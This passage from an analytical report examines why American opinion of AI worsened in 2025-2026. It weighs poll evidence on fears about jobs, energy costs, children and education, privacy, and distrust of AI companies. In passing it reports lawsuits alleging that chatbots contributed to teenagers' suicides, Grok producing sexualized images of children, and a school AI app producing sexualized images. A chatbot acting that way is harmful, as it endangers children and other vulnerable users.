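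YouGov's five-point rises are weak evidence because the later figures have a margin of error of about four points and the polls sampled different groups. The earlier polls had between 9,000 and 20,000 respondents drawn from all adults, while the spring polls each had about 1,100 drawn only from adult citizens. The PDK and Quinnipiac results are stronger evidence, and together they suggest that doubts about AI in education grew from 2024 to early 2026.

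### Children's safety

Opinion on children's safety is much more lopsided. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online, including 40% who expected a very negative one. Only 11% expected a positive effect. Among heavy AI users, 44% were favorable about education and 31% were unfavorable, but 55% expected AI to make children less safe.

Annenberg asked that question only once, so it can't show whether the fear had grown. The same is true of most other polls on children and chatbots:

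- In a survey published in January 2026, Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, found that 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, though about a third of those opponents would allow exceptions. The report, from the Institute for Family Studies, describes concern about AI as "growing rapidly" but gives no earlier figure.
- Anderson, Sidoti and Bishop (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, report Pew's first results from asking parents of teenagers about chatbots, in fall 2025. Half said their teenager used them, and about three in ten weren't sure.
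- Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in March that children aged 12 to 17 were generally more optimistic about AI than parents. Its annual study of children's AI use began only in 2026.

Neither Gallup nor AP-NORC appears to have published a repeated question about chatbots and children. YouGov has reported growing concern that AI makes mental health problems worse, but that is a broader subject. It is therefore unclear whether fear for children's safety rose sharply in 2026 or was already as common a year earlier, when pollsters weren't asking about it.

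In a February survey of 1,511 public school parents, eight in ten wanted more guardrails on AI for their children (Vilcarino, 2026, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*). The survey's sponsor, the advocacy group National Parents Union, surveyed 1,527 parents at the end of May. Its *National Parent Poll* (2026) reports that at least 79% of Republicans, of Democrats and of independents wanted the law to require each of five chatbot safeguards, including alerts to parents about harmful behavior and a parent's permission before a child could use a chatbot.

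People can support safeguards without being hostile to AI. In the May survey, parents who thought AI had a good effect on their own child outnumbered those who thought it had a bad one by four points. For social media, parents who saw a bad effect outnumbered those who saw a good one by 24 points.

### Parents compared with other adults

If worry about children had driven the turn against AI, parents should have turned against it more than other adults did. No pollster appears to have published both groups' answers to the same question at two different times, so nobody can test this directly. The next best evidence is from spring 2026, when YouGov found that parents of children under 18 were consistently more favorable to AI than other adults were.

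| Answer | Parents of children under 18 | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Letting children use AI tools is a bad idea | 42% | 58% |
| Letting children use AI tools is a good idea | 30% | 13% |
| Feel hopeful about advances in AI | 34% | 21% |
| Feel excited about advances in AI | 28% | 13% |
| Expect AI to affect their own life positively | 44% | 27% |

Parents were also less pessimistic about education. Thirty-seven percent thought AI would worsen the schooling of children born this year, compared with 51% of all adults. Mothers were less likely than fathers to call letting children use AI tools a good idea (24% versus 37%), but about equally likely to call it a bad idea.

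Judging from the results, each survey included only about 200 parents, so the gap between parents and others has a margin of error of seven or eight points, before accounting for weighting. Most of the gaps in the table are about twice that size. YouGov's opt-in panel is a more serious problem, because bogus respondents who claim both to have children and to be excited about AI would make parents look more enthusiastic than they are. Even so, the gaps would have to reverse to support the idea that parents led the backlash.

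The EdChoice survey also found that school parents' support for AI in the classroom rose by about five points between November 2025 and spring 2026, while other polls found the public growing more negative about AI. With roughly 1,300 parents surveyed each month, the rise is only slightly larger than chance would often produce, but there is no sign that parents turned against classroom AI. A third of them were still extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on their child's learning. *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (Kelley and Holquist, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey of 720 randomly recruited parents, likewise found that parents worried about the effects on learning but wanted schools to teach students to use AI responsibly.

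The Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) seems to contradict these findings. It reports that 75% of 2,000 parents surveyed by YouGov in July supported a policy to "pause the introduction of AI into schools". The institute favors tighter regulation of AI, and the published results show no neutral answer. A parent could also support some classroom uses of AI and still want schools to stop adding more. Parents may have become more negative between May and July, but the May and July questions are too different to show it.

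Age differences also suggest that parents did not lead the shift. Most parents of school-age children are between 30 and 49. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose only a quarter as much in that age group between 2024 and 2026 as it did among adults under 30, who are mostly too young to have children in school. The comparison is rough because many people in their 30s and 40s have no children, which would partly hide any change among parents.

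Parents also worry about AI's effect on work, so some who tell pollsters that AI threatens their children's future may be thinking of jobs rather than chatbots. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports that 44% of parents with children under 12 expected AI to reduce their family's long-term economic security, while 19% expected it to help. Toscano and Stone found that 38% of registered voters with children at home worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, almost as many as the 42% who worried about their children's mental health and happiness for any reason.

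### Lawsuits and school disputes

The best-known early case involving a chatbot and a child's death, that of a 14-year-old, came before the first Quinnipiac survey. CBS News reports that it drew national attention in 2024 to the dangers of children forming relationships with chatbots. The boy's mother sued Character.AI that October. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. In February 2026, CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* linked parents' concern to several such deaths. Common Sense Media had warned the month before about AI toys (January 22) and the chatbot Grok (January 27).

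The later cases and warnings came between Quinnipiac's April 2025 and March 2026 surveys, so they could have contributed to the rise in negative answers. But Quinnipiac asked about education, and a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot has little to do with whether students learn. These events were most likely to affect answers to a question about safety, which Quinnipiac did not ask.

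Most of the school disputes came too late to explain that rise. On April 16, Fortune (2026) reported that a group of experts had called for a moratorium on AI in schools. It also described pending lawsuits against Google and Character.AI, which allege that their chatbots contributed to suicides and led children to harm family members. *In Backlash Against Tech in Schools, Parents Are Winning Rollbacks* (Singer, 2026) described angry parents in Los Angeles on April 29, some of whom reported that an AI app had produced sexualized images when fourth graders used it to draw Pippi Longstocking. By May 26, according to Fortune (2026), a Los Angeles school board member had drafted a resolution to limit screens, and parents in Lower Merion, near Philadelphia, were petitioning for the right to opt their children out of digital devices.

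Much of this anger was about screens in general. The Los Angeles parents also complained about laptops in kindergarten, video games and social media during school hours. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (2026) found in a poll that May that at least 80% of voters were concerned about each of six problems with school technology, so it is impossible to tell from the poll how much AI added to their concern.

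The largest restrictions specifically on AI came later. For the 2026-27 school year, New York City banned AI through eighth grade and blocked companion chatbots in every grade. Los Angeles prohibited AI in all grades two days after New York announced its policy, the Institute for Family Studies reports. The public's doubts about AI in education had been growing since at least 2025, so they are more likely to have encouraged these policies than to have resulted from them. Annenberg's measure of AI's expected effect on the country did not worsen during the spring disputes.

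## Which fears account for the shift

More Americans expect AI to harm personal privacy than expect it to harm jobs, education or children's safety, but this doesn't show that privacy fears caused opinion to worsen. A fear that was just as common beforehand can help explain why many people dislike AI, but not why more people came to dislike it.

A fear is a believable cause of the shift if it passes four tests:

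- The fear grew while hostility was growing.
- It grew most among the groups that turned most hostile.
- People bring it up themselves when nobody gives them a list.
- When researchers raise the fear in a randomly chosen group, that group becomes more hostile than a comparison group.

Only the experiment can show whether people's fears came before their opposition to AI, because people who have already turned against AI may more readily believe bad news about it. Asking people for their reasons is useful, but they may simply repeat what they last heard.

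The tests also need to separate opposition to data centers, which rose very fast in both parties, from negative views of AI in general, which rose more slowly and mostly among adults under 30. A fear could explain one and have little to do with the other.

### Thirteen expected effects

The Annenberg Public Policy Center made the widest comparison of fears, asking what effect AI would have on 13 areas over the next ten years. The table leaves out people who expected equal good and bad effects. The net figure is the positive share minus the negative share, calculated before rounding.

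| Area | Survey (2026) | Positive | Negative | Not sure | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | June to July | 6% | 69% | 8% | −63 |
| Children's safety online | June to July | 11% | 61% | 12% | −50 |
| Employment and jobs | June to July | 12% | 58% | 7% | −47 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | June to July | 12% | 51% | 9% | −39 |
| US competition with China | Feb. to Mar. | 5% | 43% | 30% | −38 |
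| Environmental protection and sustainability | June to July | 15% | 48% | 15% | −33 |
| Mental health and well-being | Feb. to Mar. | 17% | 48% | 14% | −31 |
| Household utility costs | Feb. to Mar. | 14% | 38% | 26% | −24 |
| The creative arts | Feb. to Mar. | 22% | 43% | 10% | −21 |
| The economy | Feb. to Mar. | 19% | 38% | 17% | −19 |
| Education and skill-development | June to July | 29% | 40% | 7% | −11 |
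| Effectiveness of government services | Feb. to Mar. | 24% | 31% | 17% | −7 |
| Medical research and discoveries | Feb. to Mar. | 57% | 16% | 10% | +41 |

Annenberg warns against reading this as a single ranking, because it asked about seven areas in late winter and six in summer. It asked about jobs and utility costs at different times. Expectations of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed between late winter and summer, so timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference of more than 20 points between the two topics. But views of energy costs in particular may have worsened by summer.

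Utility costs also rank low partly because a quarter of people weren't sure. Among those who expected mainly good or mainly bad effects, 73% were negative about utility costs, compared with 83% for jobs and 58% for education.

The biggest age gap was over the environment. Sixty-seven percent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm it, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. The next largest gap was over utility costs, at 53% to 25%. Each age group had only 200 to 300 people, but chance would rarely produce gaps that wide. Annenberg asked about each area only once, so the table can't show which worries had grown. Ramakrishnan and Sanders do provide evidence that worry about the environment grew, so it may belong beside the Wall Street Journal's three groups of concerns.

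### What people say without a list

Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults talking about AI between March 23 and April 3, 2026, then transcribed and sorted what they said. It first asked how they felt about AI, "broadly speaking". The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Electricity bills and children were not among the most common worries.

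Later questions presented respondents with specific worries. One quoted an AI executive's forecast that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, and 48% of respondents reacted with fear or firm opposition. Everyone heard the forecast, so there was no comparison group to show how much of that fear it had created. Another question described how the chatbot Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualized images of children, along with many more of women. Outrage was the most common reaction, at 34%, while 13% hadn't heard of the incident. Harm to children provokes strong feelings when mentioned, but it isn't among the first things adults think of when asked about AI.

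Pew's open-ended question produced a different list. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason. Twenty-seven percent said AI was weakening human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less creative. Another 18% mentioned concerns about the accuracy of information, 17% about people's ability to control AI, and 11% about crime and other harmful uses. None of these four themes is about job loss or energy.

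The fear of losing human abilities covers adults as well as children, so it only partly overlaps with the worry about education. One teacher wrote about children's curiosity and problem-solving. The fear is stronger among the young, with 61% of adults under 30 telling Pew that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those 65 and over.

Some of these worries predate ChatGPT. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI already mentioned job loss, privacy and the prospect of AI surpassing human skills, according to a Pew report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

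People who oppose data centers mostly gave Gallup reasons that had little to do with AI itself. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that 14% mentioned dislike or distrust of AI and 12% mentioned AI replacing workers. The blogger Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that at most 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

Reddit posts have a similar emphasis. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) sorted posts opposing data centers by theme and put 43% of them in a group about scarce water and electricity, compared with 13% in one about political opposition. Reddit's users aren't typical Americans, but they weren't choosing from a list of answers.

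Bills look far more important when the pollster brings them up. In Milltown Partners' survey of nearly 7,000 voters, two-thirds cited rising bills as a reason to oppose data centers, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, an advocacy group. Far fewer opponents had mentioned costs to Gallup unprompted.

### Experiments and statistical studies

No published experiment appears to have made Americans more afraid of job loss or harm to children and then measured whether they liked AI less. The closest evidence concerns data centers.

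*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports the University of Virginia experiment that compared data centers with three other facilities. The 809 respondents liked warehouses the most, followed by nuclear plants, data centers, and landfills. They expected a data center to do the least for their town and rated its developers the most willing to break promises or hurt the community. A third of people asked about a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Among people asked about a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were skeptical.

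Cole's brief blames anxiety about AI and distrust of institutions more than the buildings themselves. The experiment can't establish this, because a data center also differs from a warehouse in electricity use, water use, jobs and ownership. Respondents' comments point at least as much to a local complaint that the town would bear the burdens while others got the benefits.

Regression studies, which estimate how strongly one attitude goes with another while holding others constant, have trouble separating fears from each other. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) combined several concerns about AI, including a threatened job, election fakes and phone scams, into one score with a reliability of 0.87 out of 1. If all eight of its questions went into the score, the average correlation between any two was about 0.46. People who fear one thing about AI tend to fear the rest, so it is hard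 to tell which fear accounts for their views. The study also treated concern as an outcome, alongside support for AI, not as a cause of that support.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, reports that people who saw AI as a threat to jobs had more negative attitudes toward it. This correlation doesn't show whether the fear or the negative attitude came first.

The closest thing to an experiment on bills is the poll E&E News described, but everyone in it heard about a hypothetical $25 charge, so it also lacked a comparison group. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that telling people about actual costs and benefits raises support by only a few percent, and concludes that people are mostly not bothered by the physical impact on their community. That conclusion is premature because the post also notes that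 people don't believe the arguments, and someone who doesn't believe a promise of low bills may still oppose data centers because they expect high ones.

### The three fears against the four tests

| Test | Jobs | Energy costs | Children and education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grew while hostility grew | Yes, from 2025 to 2026 | Yes, alongside opposition to data centers in 2026 | Education: yes, from 2025 to 2026. Children's safety: evidence missing |
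| Grew most in the groups that turned | Yes, among adults under 30 | Evidence missing | Evidence missing, though parents are less hostile than other adults |
| People name it unprompted | Yes about AI, seldom about data centers | Yes about data centers, not about AI in general | Partly: many name the loss of human abilities |
| Raising the fear raises hostility | Evidence missing | Weak: a hypothetical bill, with no comparison group | Evidence missing |

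Fear for jobs is the best-supported explanation for why young adults turned against AI. Their pessimism about jobs and their hostility to AI rose sharply in the same year. Fear for jobs explains much less of the opposition to data centers.

Growing worry about energy costs is consistent with the backlash against data centers, but other concerns grew too. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of adults who considered data centers mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% in January to 50% in August. Over the same months, the share who considered them bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and for nearby residents' quality of life from 30% to 49%. Views of their effects on local jobs and tax revenue, which developers present as benefits, also worsened by nine points each. Because views worsened on all five questions,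 some people have probably come to dislike data centers in general and rated them worse on everything.

The worry about bills may also have grown beyond what the evidence supported. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Because developers may build where they expect power to stay cheap, the study used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in capacity that have no other connection to prices. But its data stop in 2024, before most of the rise in opposition and before the costs of the 2025-26 PJM auction reached customers.

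The evidence that fears about children and education drove the shift is the least complete. The broader fear that AI makes people less capable looks like a more promising explanation, since it was the most common reason people gave in response to Pew's open-ended question and is strongest among the young. Pew would have to repeat the question to show whether this fear has grown.

### Privacy and distrust of AI companies

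Privacy had the worst score in Annenberg's table, but concern about it differs little between people who dislike AI and people who don't. Sixty-nine percent of heavy AI users and 68% of non-users expected harm to privacy, even though non-users were much more likely to expect AI to harm the country. Age made little difference either, with 72% of adults under 30 and 64% of those 65 and over expecting harm to privacy. Many Americans seem to accept losing privacy as part of using AI.

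*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2023 study in which security and surveillance risks significantly reduced Americans' trust in AI. A new scandal could therefore make privacy a cause of hostility to AI, but without a survey question about privacy repeated over time, there is no sign that privacy drove the change in 2026.

Distrust of AI companies fits the timing of the shift better, since young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell in the same year that their view of AI worsened. Other surveys had already found little trust in 2025. In April, only 5% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2025) that the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests, while 37% said they didn't and 54% didn't know enough to answer. Later that year, 15% of nearly 52,000 Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used,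 according to TokenFeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else*, a summary of a survey by Anthropic.

Masley objects that Americans like the companies building the largest data centers. In the polling he cites, only 5% strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular with the people who live near them. This is a good argument against the idea that people oppose data centers mainly to punish big technology companies. It is weaker evidence about opinion of AI, because someone can like Amazon's deliveries and still distrust its plans for AI.

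Individual leaders probably matter less than the news suggests. Most of Slingshot's respondents had little to say about specific AI companies. Elon Musk was an exception, but people's opinions of Grok depended more on what they already thought of him than on the chatbot itself. The harder problem is that distrusting AI companies and disliking AI may be nearly the same attitude, in which case one can't explain the other.

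### Anger at inequality and loyalty to a party

Some respondents connected AI with inequality without being asked. A 39-year-old musician from California told Slingshot Strategies that AI was "taking people's jobs and funneling the money upward". Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that 55% of people in Blue Rose's polling wanted to limit companies' profits from AI and hold companies financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. Both demands were in a single statement, which covers job loss as well as inequality.

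The public's general mood may also have contributed to the shift. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) quotes the view that AI arrived when Americans already felt angry and insecure, and notes that Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left both attack AI as a threat to working people. If that anger came first, it can't explain a change in 2026 without a trigger. But it could have shaped how people interpreted the news, leading them to see a layoff or a higher bill as another case of the rich gaining at their expense.

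If party loyalty shaped views of AI, we would expect Democrats to turn against it because President Trump supports it, and the polls are consistent with that. In April 2023, 50% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats had a negative view of AI, according to an Ipsos poll in Axios' *U.S. public opinion is evenly split on AI* (2023). By 2026, Democrats were the more negative party on most questions.

Party loyalty may have led Democrats to oppose data centers sooner, but it can't explain why Republicans followed. It also doesn't fit Democrats' recent views of AI itself, since the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 45% to 41% between Annenberg's two surveys.

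### "Doomers" and the news

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, attributed the backlash to the way people discuss AI. If people constantly talk about it in terms of fear, he said in a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, "you are going to drive fear". OpenAI would benefit if the problem were mainly one of communication, but his explanation could still be right.

The evidence that doomers drove the shift is weak. In Pew's 2025 survey, 17% of those who saw high risks from AI, or about one adult in ten, gave losing control of it as their main reason. The Argument's poll found that voters who believed in extinction from AI were barely more likely to treat AI as a priority. Some of the most frightening forecasts also came from inside the industry. Slingshot's question about jobs quoted an AI executive, and another question quoted Musk calling AI more dangerous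 than nuclear warheads.

The part about coverage is stronger, at least for data centers. Because few opponents live near a data center, most must have learned about the drawbacks from the media or from other people. Masley lists more than a dozen stories from 2023 to 2025 about AI's use of water and power, and argues that they had convinced the public before the building boom reached many communities. Politicians repeated a claim that electricity bills had risen 267%, but that figure was for the wholesale price at a single point on the grid. Masley says he is uncertain, and he withdrew one piece of evidence after a commenter showed that a survey had presented its results misleadingly. Nobody appears to have tested his explanation by comparing coverage with opinion month by month.

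Coverage can also be negative because the events it reports are negative. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, aren't convinced they will be among AI's winners. The article concludes that better messaging won't end the backlash. Blue Rose's tests fit that view. Gizmodo reports that respondents who distrusted the claim that AI won't cause widespread job losses outnumbered those who trusted it by 41 points.

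### The case that the public is ambivalent

At the end of 2025, Vox's *The political backlash to AI is overstated* argued that strategists were misreading the polls and that Americans felt "unease and ambivalence" about AI, not hatred. In one Blue Rose poll, 40% were optimistic and 36% pessimistic. In Gallup's polling, 79% thought it important for the United States to have the most advanced AI, and 56% wanted the government to spend more on AI research.

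Other surveys support this. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that 49% of adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, yet 61% at least somewhat agreed that they supported research involving it. Echelon Insights, a polling firm, asked voters the same questions in July 2023 and August 2025, and the share who were worried about AI fell from 49% to 40%. That matches the dip in Gallup's series and gives another reason to doubt that fear had been building steadily since ChatGPT's release.

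Vox went too far in concluding that two-thirds of Americans expected AI to have a positive or neutral effect on the country. It based this on the 35% who expected a negative effect, but the remainder would also include people who weren't sure.

The strongest objection is that polls miss how intensely some people feel. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes dozens of hostile comments that respondents left at the end of its survey, including one from a parent who said ChatGPT had "brainwashed our teen", and argues that multiple-choice answers can't capture such feelings. But the institute didn't formally code the comments, and people with strong views are more likely to leave one. When Slingshot asked all its respondents to speak freely, the largest group had mixed feelings.

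Mixed opinion in December 2025 also didn't mean that opinion would stay mixed. The Vox article cited a Navigator survey in which 49% of voters viewed AI favorably and 41% unfavorably. By September 2026, unfavorable views outnumbered favorable ones in Navigator's polling, though the two were about level again in October.
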